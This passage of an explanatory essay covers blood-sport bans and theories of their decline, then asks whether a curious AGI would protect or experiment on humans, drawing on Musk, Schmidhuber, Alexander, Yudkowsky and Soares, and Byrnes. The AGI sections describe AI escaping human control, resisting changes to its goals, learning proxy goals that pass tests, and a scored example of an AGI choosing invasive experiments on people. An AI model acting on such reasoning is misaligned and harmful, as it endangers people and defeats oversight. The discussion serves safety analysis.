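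| England and Wales, Hunting Act 2004 | Bans hunting wild mammals with dogs, with exceptions | In force; the government promised in 2025 to ban trail hunting too |
| Colombia, Law 2385 of 2024 | Bans bullfighting after a transition | Transition under way; the full ban is due in 2027 |
| Mexico City, 2025 reform | Bans killing bulls and using sharp weapons on them | Traditional bullfights remain illegal in the city |
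| Trophy import rules | Vary by country and species | Several European bans; the United States still issues permits |

In trail hunting, riders and hounds follow a scent laid in advance. It could be a harmless substitute for foxhunting, but opponents say hunts use it as a cover for chasing foxes.

As Congress passed it, Colombia's bullfighting ban, *Ley 2385 de 2024* (2024), exempted cockfights, *coleo* (in which riders pull a bull down by its tail) and *corralejas* (in which crowds enter a ring with bulls). President Gustavo Petro signed the law and, according to 2LT's *Court rejects appeal as Colombia phases out bullfighting, cockfighting* (2025), said he could not tell the world that killing sentient beings for entertainment is culture. In September 2025 the Constitutional Court upheld the ban and struck down all three exemptions, according to a later judgment by the same court (Corte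 Constitucional, 2025). Noticias Ambientales' *Colombia permanently bans bullfighting* reports that the decision was unanimous and that the three-year transition is meant to help people in the business find other work.

*Corte ratifica prohibición de coleo, corridas, corralejas y peleas de gallos* (Farnetano, 2026) describes a further ruling that rejected claims against the ban based on the right to work, and gives 2027 as the end date for cockfights as well. A November 2026 draft decree from two ministries would have let bullfighters use lances, barbed sticks and swords again during the transition (*Un borrador de decreto busca flexibilizar las normas de eventos taurinos*, El Espectador, 2026). The government withdrew the draft almost immediately and ruled out bullfighting's return (*Gobierno retira borrador de decreto sobre corridas de toros*, Rico Muñoz, 2026). Days later, *Temporadas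 taurinas en Cali y Manizales están en incertidumbre por restricciones legales* (El Espectador, 2026) reported that the promoter in Cali had decided not to hold a 2026 season and that the Manizales season was in doubt.

On 18 November 2026, Mexico's Chamber of Deputies passed the country's first national animal welfare law by 470 votes to none. The law bans dogfights but not bullfights or cockfights, according to Quadratín Guerrero's *Ley de bienestar animal no prohíbe corridas de toros* (2026). Mexico has left its states to decide whether to ban those.

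Both opponents of bullfighting and the bullfighting industry have welcomed Mexico's new animal welfare law. CAS International's *Historic animal welfare law in Mexico* (2026), from a group that campaigns against bullfighting, stresses that bullfights get no exemption from the general ban on abuse and that states have a year to bring their own laws into line. Diario de Yucatán's *Nueva ley de bienestar animal deja en manos de los estados regular* (2026) reports that the industry sees an opportunity to bring bullfights back. The outcome will depend on the state legislatures once the government has enacted the law.

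Rules on trophy imports have spread mainly since a hunter killed Cecil the lion in 2015. Australia and France stopped imports of lion trophies that year, and the Netherlands, Finland and Belgium later banned trophies from many more species. In Britain, the House of Commons passed a bill to ban imports in 2023, but opponents in the House of Lords delayed the bill until it ran out of time. Labour promised a ban before it won the 2024 election. The United States imports more trophies than any other country and still lets hunters bring home lion and elephant trophies with a permit. Much of the argument has been about whether hunting fees protect wildlife, so a country that allows imports may still care about animals.

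### Why did blood sports decline?

In *Man and the Natural World* (1983), the historian Keith Thomas traced a growing concern for animals in England between 1500 and 1800. He connected it with the growth of towns and with industries that relied less on animals' muscles. A prosperous Londoner who kept a spaniel and never had to drive an ox or kill a pig could easily be tender-hearted toward them. If Thomas is right, concern should begin among people who live far from farms, and people should go on using animals in the ways they still depend on, but out of sight, as in slaughterhouses.

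Living in a town may make people squeamish about hurting animals. That fits much of the British record, but it doesn't explain where blood sports survived. Bull-baiting lasted longest in the industrial towns of the English Midlands, and Spain's busiest bullring is in its largest city. Towns also provide a paying audience for these sports.

Norbert Elias, a German sociologist, emphasised self-restraint instead. As states grew strong enough to keep the peace, he argued, the upper classes had to control their tempers, and open violence began to disgust them. In *Quest for Excitement* (1986), written with Eric Dunning, he applied this argument to foxhunting. Earlier hunters had often killed their prey themselves and eaten it. Foxhunters trained their hounds to ignore other animals, followed on horseback while the hounds killed the fox, and did not eat it. Elias concluded that the pleasure had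 moved from the kill to the chase.

If so, sports should become tamer step by step, until the animal's death is no longer necessary. Some have, such as the bull games of the Camargue. But English foxhunters, who could have followed an artificial scent at any time, fought for years to keep hunting live foxes. They had also started hunting foxes partly because deer had become scarce, a reason unrelated to self-restraint. Elias explains why a gentleman might prefer not to kill the fox himself, but that preference does not help the fox.

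In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that reading, travel and reasoned argument widened the moral circle, the set of beings whose welfare people care about, and that this led to kinder treatment of animals and helped end slavery and judicial torture. If so, different harms to animals should decline together. Hunting and blood sports have declined in many rich countries, but the number of chickens people slaughter each year has risen from under 7 billion in 1961 to more than 70 billion, and rich countries account for a good part of that. Kindness to animals also does not always accompany kindness to people, as Nazi Germany passed strict animal-protection laws and banned hunting with hounds. Pinker discusses the Nazi case and doubts that concern for animals will go as far as concern for people has, partly because people like meat.

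Class politics explains the order of the British bans better than any of these theories. When Parliament debated a ban on bull-baiting in 1800, William Windham objected that it would take away poor people's amusement while gentlemen kept their hunting and shooting. The bill failed by two votes. In 1809 the clergyman Sydney Smith mocked the Society for the Suppression of Vice, saying it pursued only the vices of people with less than £500 a year. The 1835 Act banned baiting but not foxhunting, which Parliament didn't ban until 2004. By then Labour had a large majority, and some of its MPs plainly enjoyed taking a sport away from the rich.

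But rich men had also owned fighting cocks, and the 1835 Act did not spare cockfighting. In Colombia the order was nearly the reverse, since Congress banned bullfighting, which has wealthy patrons, and exempted the cockfights and *corralejas* that many poorer people enjoy. Influence still seems to matter in both countries, but in a modern democracy a sport can gain it through the number of its followers as well as their wealth. Millions of British voters fish, which may be why the Hunting Act left angling alone, although anglers also catch wild animals for pleasure.

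These explanations are partly compatible. The disapproval may have come from townspeople, clergy and readers, while the distribution of power determined whose sport it targeted. None of the explanations makes income the main cause, though Thomas's comes closest, since a society needs some wealth to stop depending on animal labour.

### Comparing countries

In 2009 Michael Manfredo, Tara Teel and Kenneth Henry compared attitudes to wildlife across 19 western American states. In states where people were richer, better educated and more urban, more residents saw wild animals as fellow beings, and fewer saw them mainly as something to use. The finding fits the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory that people who grow up with material security care less about survival and more about other values. But wealth, education and urban living usually occur together, so a comparison of 19 states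 cannot show which of them matters.

Joshua Frank asked in 2008 whether there is an "animal welfare Kuznets curve", in which harm to animals rises with income and then falls, as the economist Simon Kuznets had proposed for inequality. Frank found some support for the idea, and British animal experiments have roughly followed this pattern. But we can't infer from one country's laboratories when, or whether, harm from fishing or shooting will fall.

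In 2013, however, Michael Morris found that better treatment of animals was more closely related to income equality than to income level. A 2022 survey of 36 countries by Kelly Kirkland and her colleagues similarly found that people who trusted others less, or thought their society more unequal, tended to have smaller moral circles. These are correlations too, and something else, such as good government, could make a country both more equal and kinder to animals.

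Richer countries do not consistently have better animal protection laws. In 2020 the charity World Animal Protection graded the laws of 50 countries from A to G. No country got an A. Six rich European countries got a B, but India got a C, the United States a D and Japan an E. The grades do not measure how well officials enforce the laws, and a campaigning charity chose what to grade, so India's animals may not be better off than America's. Still, if wealth strongly determined what people were willing to forbid, the United States should not rank below India, which has a small fraction of its income.

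Nearly all such comparisons share several problems. Rich countries also tend to be urban, democratic and well supplied with charities, so the effect of wealth is hard to isolate. The European Union's 27 members share many laws, so their results are not independent. Surveys are hard to compare because people who live under strict rules may feel little need for stricter ones, and so look less concerned than people who live under weak rules. National averages can also mislead. Even if people in richer countries care more about animals on average, the people who shoot lions are usually rich, and their numbers may grow along with their neighbours' disapproval.

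### Wealth and campaigns

Countries have banned blood sports at very different levels of income, and some rich countries still allow them. By the usual historical estimates, Britain was poorer per person when it banned bull-baiting in 1835 than India is now. Kenya banned sport hunting in 1977, and Costa Rica did so in 2012. Spain is roughly ten times as rich per person as Britain was in 1835, and bullfights still fill Las Ventas in Madrid.

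An organised campaign preceded most of the bans. In 1824, eleven years before the Act against baiting, British reformers founded the society that became the RSPCA, and after the Act passed the society prosecuted offenders. Campaigns can also change what people will pay for. In 2013 the documentary *Blackfish* drew attention to the treatment of killer whales at SeaWorld, an American chain of marine parks. Attendance fell, and in 2016 the company agreed to stop breeding them, although its customers were no richer than in 2013.

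Political effort can also go in the other direction, as it did with the Madrid government's programme. In 2014 India's Supreme Court banned *jallikattu*, a Tamil sport in which men try to hang on to a bull's hump. Huge crowds protested against the ban in 2017, the state government legalised the sport again, and the court upheld the new law in 2023.

Once a campaign exists, wealth probably helps it. Wealth gives people the time and money to support charities, and it lets governments compensate those who lose their work. It also pays for substitutes. Films took over much of the market for exhibitions of foreign peoples, and developing laboratory tests without animals takes expensive research. A substitute makes a ban easier to pass because fewer people lose something they value, but some people usually still miss the original. Mexico City still allows bullfights without bloodshed, yet Peralta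 (2026), in *Greetings from Mexico City, where a bullfighting ban doesn't stop this matador*, describes a bullfighter there who still rehearses the banned kind, with a partner playing the bull.

Economic growth has often increased the harm where there is no effective campaign against it. China's marine parks multiplied as the country grew richer. Britain banned baiting nearly two centuries ago and foxhunting in 2004, but people there with plenty of food and other entertainment still pay to shoot tens of millions of captive-reared birds. No campaign has yet persuaded Parliament to stop them.

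## Would a curious AGI protect humans or experiment on them?

Curiosity has led people to treat animals in very different ways. Jane Goodall spent years in a Tanzanian forest watching wild chimpanzees, while Harry Harlow kept infant monkeys alone in steel chambers. Neither needed the answers for food or safety, so abundance would not have stopped them. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, expects a curious AI to be more like Goodall because he thinks it would find humans interesting and therefore want them to survive. His critics reply that scientists sometimes dissect the animals that fascinate them.

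### Musk's proposal

Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* traces the idea to April 2023, when Musk told Fox News that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" to understand the universe. In July he called this the best idea he had for making AI safe, Dezeen reported. Two days later he explained his reasoning in a live talk on Twitter, quoted in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023). He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any human) would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He thought the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity.

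Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming it with morality, partly because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried about the "Waluigi effect" (named after Luigi's nasty counterpart in Nintendo's games), the idea that an AI trained to be good can easily flip into the opposite. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He shared Musk's unease about imposing one culture's morality, but found little evidence for the Waluigi effect. He noted that OpenAI's heavy training against Nazism had simply made ChatGPT anti-Nazi. Alexander added that if such flips did happen, a curious AI could turn into one that preferred moon rocks to cities.

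Musk extended his argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said an AI that wants to understand the universe has to be curious about everything in it, including where humanity will go. Wiping people out, he argued, would gain it the materials for a tiny number of extra robots but lose it the chance to see how humans develop. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that humans also try to understand the universe but don't help chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set up protected zones for them.

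Human treatment of chimpanzees is a mixed precedent. Goodall's curiosity grew into affection, and she campaigned for them for decades. But chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. The resemblance to humans that makes them interesting also made them useful to laboratories. American scientists infected chimpanzees with hepatitis and HIV for decades before the main government funder withdrew its support in 2015.

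Musk told Patel that humans could not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, though he said he was talking about probabilities rather than certainties. In August 2026 he reportedly told staff at Cursor, a software company that SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, finds this absurd, since it hardly matters who builds the AI first if nobody can control it. The remark makes more sense given the distinction Musk drew between control and values in the Patel interview. Whoever builds the first such AI might influence its values, even if nobody can control it afterwards. People's safety would then depend entirely on whether those values protected them.

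The company's own documents emphasise truth more than curiosity. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes xAI's model, Grok, as "truth-seeking", which it defines as the relentless pursuit of what is objectively true. SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* similarly describes Grok as an assistant designed to maximise truth and objectivity. To keep models under control, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) relies on oversight, training against deception and flattery, and tests in closed environments. None of these measures depends on a curious AI being friendly. How well xAI carries them out is less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, reports that the former members of its safety team have left, and that Musk responded that safety was everyone's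 job.

Musk has described another way to give an AI good values. In August 2026, he told SpaceX employees that Grok would train on their work and inherit their ideas and beliefs, and that they should think of themselves as its parents (Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*, 2026). If this worked, Grok would have values besides curiosity to restrain it. But people sometimes inherit a taste for trophy hunting from their parents, so inherited values might not stop Grok from harming humans.

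### Schmidhuber's version

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since about 1990, is also optimistic. The title of a 2017 interview with him in The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, resembles Musk’s view. But in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he predicted that AIs would at first be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, then lose interest once they understood these things. Other AIs would then become their best source of new information.

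In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber compared this to frogs, which are mostly interested in other frogs. He added that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than ants, and that all the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its people. (A 2022 estimate by Patrick Schultheiss and his colleagues put the figure at about a fifth.)

Musk therefore relies on AI staying interested in humans, whereas Schmidhuber expects it to become interested in something else and leave humans alone. The comparison with ants is only partly reassuring. Builders seldom hate ants, but they don't move a road to spare a nest. Ants have survived human indifference largely because they are tiny, numerous and quick to breed, and humans would be much easier to wipe out by accident.

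### How programmers make an agent curious

Schmidhuber's prediction follows from one way of programming curiosity, and other ways lead to different predictions. Programmers usually add curiosity to a reinforcement learning system, which tries actions and repeats those that earn reward. Such systems learn poorly when reward is rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. An agent that DeepMind described in 2015 matched a professional game tester at many Atari games but scored zero at this one, because it hardly ever reached a reward by chance.

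A curiosity bonus gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The simplest bonus is the agent's own prediction error:

reward = (*ŝ* − *s*)²

where *ŝ* is what the agent predicted it would observe next and *s* is what it did observe. A familiar room earns it almost nothing, so it goes looking for places where its predictions fail. Deepak Pathak and his colleagues showed in 2017 that an agent with only this kind of reward, and no points from the game, could learn to get through about a third of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

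The method fails when something is impossible to predict. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is always 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, and it could collect that error as reward forever without learning anything. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. Yuri Burda and his colleagues demonstrated it in 2018 by putting a television in a virtual maze and letting an agent change the channel to a random picture. The agent took far longer to learn to reach the end of the maze.

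Alexander describes a dangerous version of the same failure. Some formal definitions of complexity rank humans above moon rocks but rank random noise above both. An AI whose curiosity was based on such a definition might behave well in training and later want to replace people with noise. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a flaw like this, and that an AI might be most attracted to something humans would find very boring.

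In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead of error:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

The agent now gets no reward for predicting the coin, because its error is 0.25 both before and after. If its error on a learnable pattern falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and then to 0.01, it gets a reward of 0.16 and then 0.08, with almost nothing left to gain. An AGI with this reward would get bored of humans once it could predict them as well as it ever would. Schmidhuber told Fridman this, and it weakens Musk's argument. Humans would keep changing and so keep surprising the AGI to some extent, but it would compare what it could learn from them with what it could learn elsewhere.

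Researchers have recently applied curiosity to language models. In 2024 Zhang-Wei Hong and his colleagues trained one model to find prompts that made another give harmful answers, with a bonus for prompts unlike those it had already tried. In 2025 Loris Gaven and his colleagues built an agent that predicts its own learning progress and uses the predictions to choose what to practise. The same year, Runpeng Dai and his colleagues trained models on mathematics with a bonus for answers to which the model gave a low probability, which encouraged it to try less familiar solutions.

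In each of these projects, curiosity makes a system better at a job that people have chosen for it. None of them tests what a very powerful AI would do if curiosity were its main goal. But Hong's project illustrates that a system can be rewarded for novelty while looking for ways to cause harm, though its purpose was to find harmful answers so that developers could prevent them.

### Does an AGI need a curiosity drive?

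Byrnes thinks that brain-like AGI would need a curiosity drive early in training. In *Two subsystems* he points out that curiosity seems essential for good performance in machine learning and that humans appear to have it innately. A system that knows nothing about the world cannot work out which information would be useful, so something has to push it to explore. Once it has learned that new information helps it reach its goals, its designers could probably turn the drive off.

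Byrnes also doubts that curiosity alone would make an AGI interested in people. It might spend eternity finding patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in Rule 110, a very simple program that produces endlessly complicated patterns. He expects AGI to need a further drive to pay attention to things like human activity, language or technology, at least early in training. Human newborns seem to have a similar drive, since they are drawn to faces. If Byrnes is right, an AGI would find humans interesting partly because its designers gave it that drive, and Musk could not assume that every curious mind would find them interesting. An AGI that paid attention to humans might still not treat them kindly, just as a hunter pays close attention to a deer.

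Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that a superintelligence would probably not feel curious at all. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an essay on the book's website, they argue that curiosity is only one way to get useful information. An AI could instead calculate what the information is worth. In decision theory, this value is

value of information = E[max *U*(*a* | *x*)] − max *U*(*a*)

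where *U*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a*, *x* is the answer that the agent might learn, and E is the average over the possible answers. In words, it is how well the agent expects to do if it learns the answer before acting, minus how well it expects to do if it acts now.

Suppose an AGI has a safe plan worth 6 and a bold plan worth 10 if people accept it and 0 if they resist. If it thinks the two reactions are equally likely, it chooses the safe plan, because the bold one is worth only 5 on average. But it could learn which reaction to expect by running a reliable experiment on a few people. It would then choose the bold plan if people would accept it and the safe plan if they would resist, for an average of 8. The information is therefore worth 2, and the AGI should run the experiment if the downsides, measured on the same scale, are less than that. The AGI doesn't need curiosity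 to reach this conclusion, and it would stop experimenting once further answers could not change its plans.

People often find something valuable by investigating what they had no particular reason to investigate, such as an odd patch of ground with treasure buried under it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this objection that an AI could notice how often such things happen and set aside some effort for investigating oddities when doing so takes few resources. It would also know when to stop. In their example, an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might use up a whole galaxy trying different recipes, then turn every other galaxy into the best cheesecake it found and eat that forever. A human would find this unbearably boring, but the AI would have no reason to mind the repetition.

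Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI that begins with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation. This depends on whether the AI values curiosity for its own sake or only as a means to something else. They also argue in the same essay that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to be changed into one that wants happiness, because fewer cubes would result. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted discovery for its own sake would refuse to give up its curiosity. They allow that some AIs may come to want such things for their own sake, as humans did, but think it more likely that a superintelligence would rely on calculation.

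### Interested in what?

An AGI with a lasting curiosity about humans might still harm them. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". The AGI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might find both interesting, and make half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happened.

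The joke about the control group has a serious point, which is that scientists often have to interfere with something to find out what causes what. Harlow could not have separated the effects of milk and touch just by watching monkeys with their mothers. The same problem arises in studying an undisturbed human society. Children of rich parents do better at school, for example, but they also have different genes, homes, neighbours and teachers. An AGI could learn a good deal from natural experiments and statistics, but it would get a clearer answer by assigning babies to families at random.

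Alexander also expects a curious AGI to lose interest in human flourishing. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments like Curt Richter's, which timed how long rats would swim before they drowned. He suggests that an AGI might likewise study human flourishing for a thousand years and then prefer to study intelligent lizard-people. Even if it wanted to keep studying humans, it could dissect a few thousand, learn the general principles and simulate the rest. He guesses that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals and finally take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

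Musk has a reasonable reply to part of this. Human history happens only once, and an AGI that destroyed humanity could not go back to study questions it thought of later. This gives the AGI a reason to preserve humanity, but not necessarily to treat people well. It could leave one population undisturbed as a record and experiment on another, much as humans have both nature reserves and animal laboratories. It might also decide that a detailed scan of humanity was good enough to replace the original.

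Giving an AGI the right kind of curiosity is a separate problem. If developers reward behaviour that looks curious, the AI may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. Alexander imagines an AI that explores Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune and passes every test, but whose actual goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would make the world harder to know.

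In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares see an early warning in Grok. xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident shows that asking for truth can produce something quite different, though it is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would want. It happened even though xAI has had years of practice with systems far weaker than the one Musk hopes to make safe.

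Alexander therefore prefers an AI that follows orders. Musk could tell such an AI to be maximally curious, then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. He couldn't stop it this way if curiosity itself were its goal. This is a strong argument against making curiosity the only safeguard, although someone might give an obedient AI cruel orders.

### Are humans the best use of their atoms?

Musk's comparison of humanity with rocks leaves out the many other things an AGI could make from the matter on Earth. Patel raised this in the interview, suggesting that humans were less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that a few more identical robots would add little, whereas humans add variety. Mowshowitz answers that an AI that valued variety could make varied robots. He adds that leaving people alone to see what happens is unlikely to be the best way to make the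 universe as interesting as possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, in reply to both xAI and Schmidhuber. On their account, Schmidhuber thought that an AI that loved simple explanations would come to love humans, because humans are so good at finding such explanations. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, and humans make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical, or into a more efficient wheel factory. They suggest that the mistake of expecting an AI to keep humans because they provide something it loves is easier to see with symmetry than with truth or curiosity, which sound like virtues.

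Even if the AI had an unusual taste that only humans could satisfy, it would not have to keep the humans who are alive now, or let them live as they liked. Farmers had no cheaper source of eggs than hens, so they bred hens that laid more and kept them in cramped conditions, and cattle farmers decide which animals mate. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* concludes that people would probably suffer horribly if an AI found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible. If it valued them only as a historical record, it might preserve their brains or store a description of their atoms.

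This argument assumes that the AI tries to get as much as possible of whatever it values, which people often don't do. A collector with one good Roman coin may not want ten thousand, and someone who loves birds doesn't usually want to fill the Earth with them. An AGI whose interest in each kind of thing declined as it acquired more might keep a human civilisation as one curiosity among many, since Earth would be a tiny part of what it could use. But it could still manage the humans in whatever way made them most interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people would be safe only if the AI cared about them at least a little for their own sake.

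### When experiments cost nothing

An AGI that cared a little about people might still harm them, depending on what else it could do. An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose that an AGI scores each possible study as

score = information − resource cost − *w* × harm

where *w* is how much weight it gives to harming people. Let *w* be 0.5, so that it is willing to cause two units of harm to gain one unit of information. It can do an invasive study on captive people, observe people without disturbing them, or run a detailed simulation that harms nobody.

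| Study | Information | Resource cost | Harm | Score under scarcity | Score when resources are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive study | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Observation | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Simulation | 10 | 20 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

Without the simulation, the AGI chooses observation over the invasive study by 5 to 3 when resources are scarce. When resources are free, it chooses the invasive study by 8 to 6, though it cares about people exactly as much as before. Only the resources required for the invasive study had been protecting them. With the simulation available, abundance makes people safer, because the AGI can now use a harmless method that previously required far too many resources. Abundance can therefore make a curious AGI more or less dangerous, depending on whether it has a good substitute for the invasive study.

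Costs would probably fall gradually. If every cost in the table falls to a fraction *k* of its original level, the invasive study beats observation when

*k* + *w* < 1

and the simulation beats the invasive study when

*k* < 4*w*/15

With *w* at 0.5, the AGI observes people until costs have halved. It experiments on them until costs fall to about 13% of their original level, then switches to simulation. In this example, people are in most danger from an AGI that is rich but not yet rich enough to simulate them.

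Greater concern for people can close this gap. If *w* is above about 0.79, the AGI goes straight from observation to simulation and never chooses the invasive study. Without a simulation, *w* would have to be at least 1 to rule out the invasive study at every level of cost. If *w* is zero, the AGI has no reason to choose the simulation when it costs more than the invasive study, and it is indifferent between them when both are free.

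The example can also represent a loss of interest in observation. Suppose that a second round of observation yields half as much information as the first, 3 instead of 6. Its score under scarcity is then 2, so the invasive study, at 3, becomes the better choice. An AGI that began by watching people peacefully could start experimenting on them because it had already learned the easy things, even if its values and wealth stayed the same.

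These numbers are arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on how much the AGI could learn from a simulation. Like a computer model of a mouse, a simulation built from existing knowledge may leave out what the AGI wants to discover. The AGI could avoid this problem by scanning brains in enough detail to copy mechanisms that it didn't yet understand. But the scanning might harm the people, and experimenting on the copies might be harmful too.

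### Could simulated people suffer?

The table lists the simulation's harm as zero, but nobody knows whether that is right. Many philosophers hold that a mind depends on how its parts interact rather than on what they are made of. If so, a simulation that copied every relevant process in a frightened person's brain would be frightened too. John Searle disagreed, and pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, and its supporters also think that an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious even if it simulated a human brain perfectly.

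Whether simulating people would be harmful depends largely on how detailed the simulations are. The residents of the computer game SimCity are little more than lists of preferences about matters like traffic, and hardly anyone thinks they suffer. Alexander suggests that an AI might use crude simulations like these when they take fewer resources. But an AGI that wanted to know how people respond to grief or torture would learn more from a faithful copy of a person, and the more faithful the copy, the stronger the case that it could suffer. The simulations that would best replace experiments on people are therefore also the most likely to be harmful in themselves.

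In the invented example, suppose the simulation causes harm *h* to the people in it. If an AGI counted that harm, it would give the simulation a score of 10 − 0.5*h* when resources are free. The simulation would score lower than the invasive study if *h* were more than 4, and lower than observation if *h* were more than 8. If the AGI wrongly assumed that copies felt nothing, it would give the simulation a score of 10 and choose it whatever the value of *h*.

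The scale could then be enormous, because an AGI with spare resources could copy the same frightened simulated person a trillion times, while a laboratory has to breed, house and feed each monkey. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the mistreatment of conscious beings inside a computer "mind crime", and warned that an AI might create vast numbers of them to learn about human psychology and then delete them.

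## Would humanlike sympathy and a wish for approval restrain an AGI?

An AGI would have a reason not to run painful experiments on people, or on simulated copies of them, if their suffering felt bad to it. Most humans feel this kind of sympathy, and most also want others to think well of them. These feelings prevent a good deal of harm. But most of the people who hunted for trophies, whipped a chained bear or kept infant monkeys in steel chambers had these feelings too, so it matters how the feelings work and when they fail to prevent harm.

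### A hypothesis about sympathy

Steven Byrnes proposes a detailed mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and develops it in *Social drives 1* (2025). He starts by asking how the thought "my friend has failed her exam" can make someone feel bad. The innate part of the brain produces rewards but has no concept of an exam. The learning part builds that concept from experience, so no gene can specify in advance which pattern of brain activity will mean this. Something must therefore connect the thought to the innate circuitry.

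Suppose you meet your friend Zoe, who looks upset. On Byrnes's account, this happens:

1. Innate detectors in your brainstem respond to simple cues such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that you are thinking about another person, which Byrnes now calls the "social attention reflex".
2. The signal turns your attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own bodily feelings.
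3. Your brain has learned from your own life which thoughts go with displeasure, and Zoe's face brings up one of them. Because you are not attending to your own body at that moment, the innate circuitry treats the displeasure as hers.
4. The circuitry then gives you a reward or a penalty. Which one you get depends on whether you see Zoe as a friend or an enemy, and its size depends on how important she seems to you.

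Learning extends the response to people who are not there, so a message about Zoe's exam can upset you too. In simplified form,

reward = *f* × *a* × *p*

where *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, *a* is how important the person seems, and *p* is how pleased or displeased they seem. If *f* is 1, *a* is 0.5 and *p* is −8, you get −4, an example of what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. If Zoe were an enemy, with *f* at −1, you would get +4 and enjoy her misfortune.

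This is a hypothesis, and nobody has found the circuit in a human brain. Byrnes is confident about the general division between learning and innate circuitry, but describes his accounts of particular instincts as speculative and oversimplified at best. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises the division, but it is compatible with many other theories of sympathy. Rats will free a trapped rat if they feel friendly towards it, which gives the hypothesis some support. But Byrnes acknowledges that a simpler instinct could explain this, such as finding another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

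A reader of *Social drives 1* raised some awkward cases, including a soldier who feels compassion for a wounded enemy. Byrnes answered that people can switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two, depending on what they notice. The reader replied that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went. Byrnes agreed that this was a risk, and doubted that psychological experiments could settle the matter, because he could easily explain either result. Being able to explain either result is a serious weakness in a theory, but it matters less for his list of the ways sympathy fails, because several of them have independent evidence.

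### Five ways to feel nothing

| Why sympathy fails | Animal case |
|---|---|
| The person is not thinking about the victim | Zoo visitors seldom think about the healthy animals that staff kill out of sight |
| The person notices the victim but doesn't feel that anyone is there | An angler sees a fish, which cannot scream, as a wriggling object |
| The victim seems to be an enemy | A shepherd is glad to see a wolf in pain |
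| The victim seems unimportant | A gamekeeper hardly notices the death of one pheasant among thousands |
| The victim seems to be doing well | Visitors think a captive dolphin is happy because its jaw curves like a smile |

In the first two cases, the circuit never activates. Seeing the victim as an enemy reverses the sign of *f*, seeing it as unimportant makes *a* small, and misreading its feelings makes *p* inaccurate.

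Stronger sympathy would not correct all of these mistakes. Someone who loves dolphins can still mistake their smile for happiness, and may buy more tickets because of it. An AGI that cared a lot about people could make a similar mistake if it judged their welfare by how contented they looked.

### Helping or looking away

Sympathy Reward makes Zoe's distress unpleasant for you, and you can end the unpleasantness by helping her or by thinking about something else. If you had no other motive, you would choose whichever was easier, and thinking about something else usually takes almost no effort. Byrnes therefore thinks the interesting puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend.

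Part of his answer is that anxiety can hold people's attention on something they would prefer to ignore. Another part is that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate. If helping brings pride *g* and looking away brings shame *s*, you will help rather than look away when

*c* − *g* < *d* + *s*

In 1981 Daniel Batson and his colleagues published an experiment on this choice. They had 44 female students watch a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Some students could leave after two of the ten rounds, while others would have to watch all ten.

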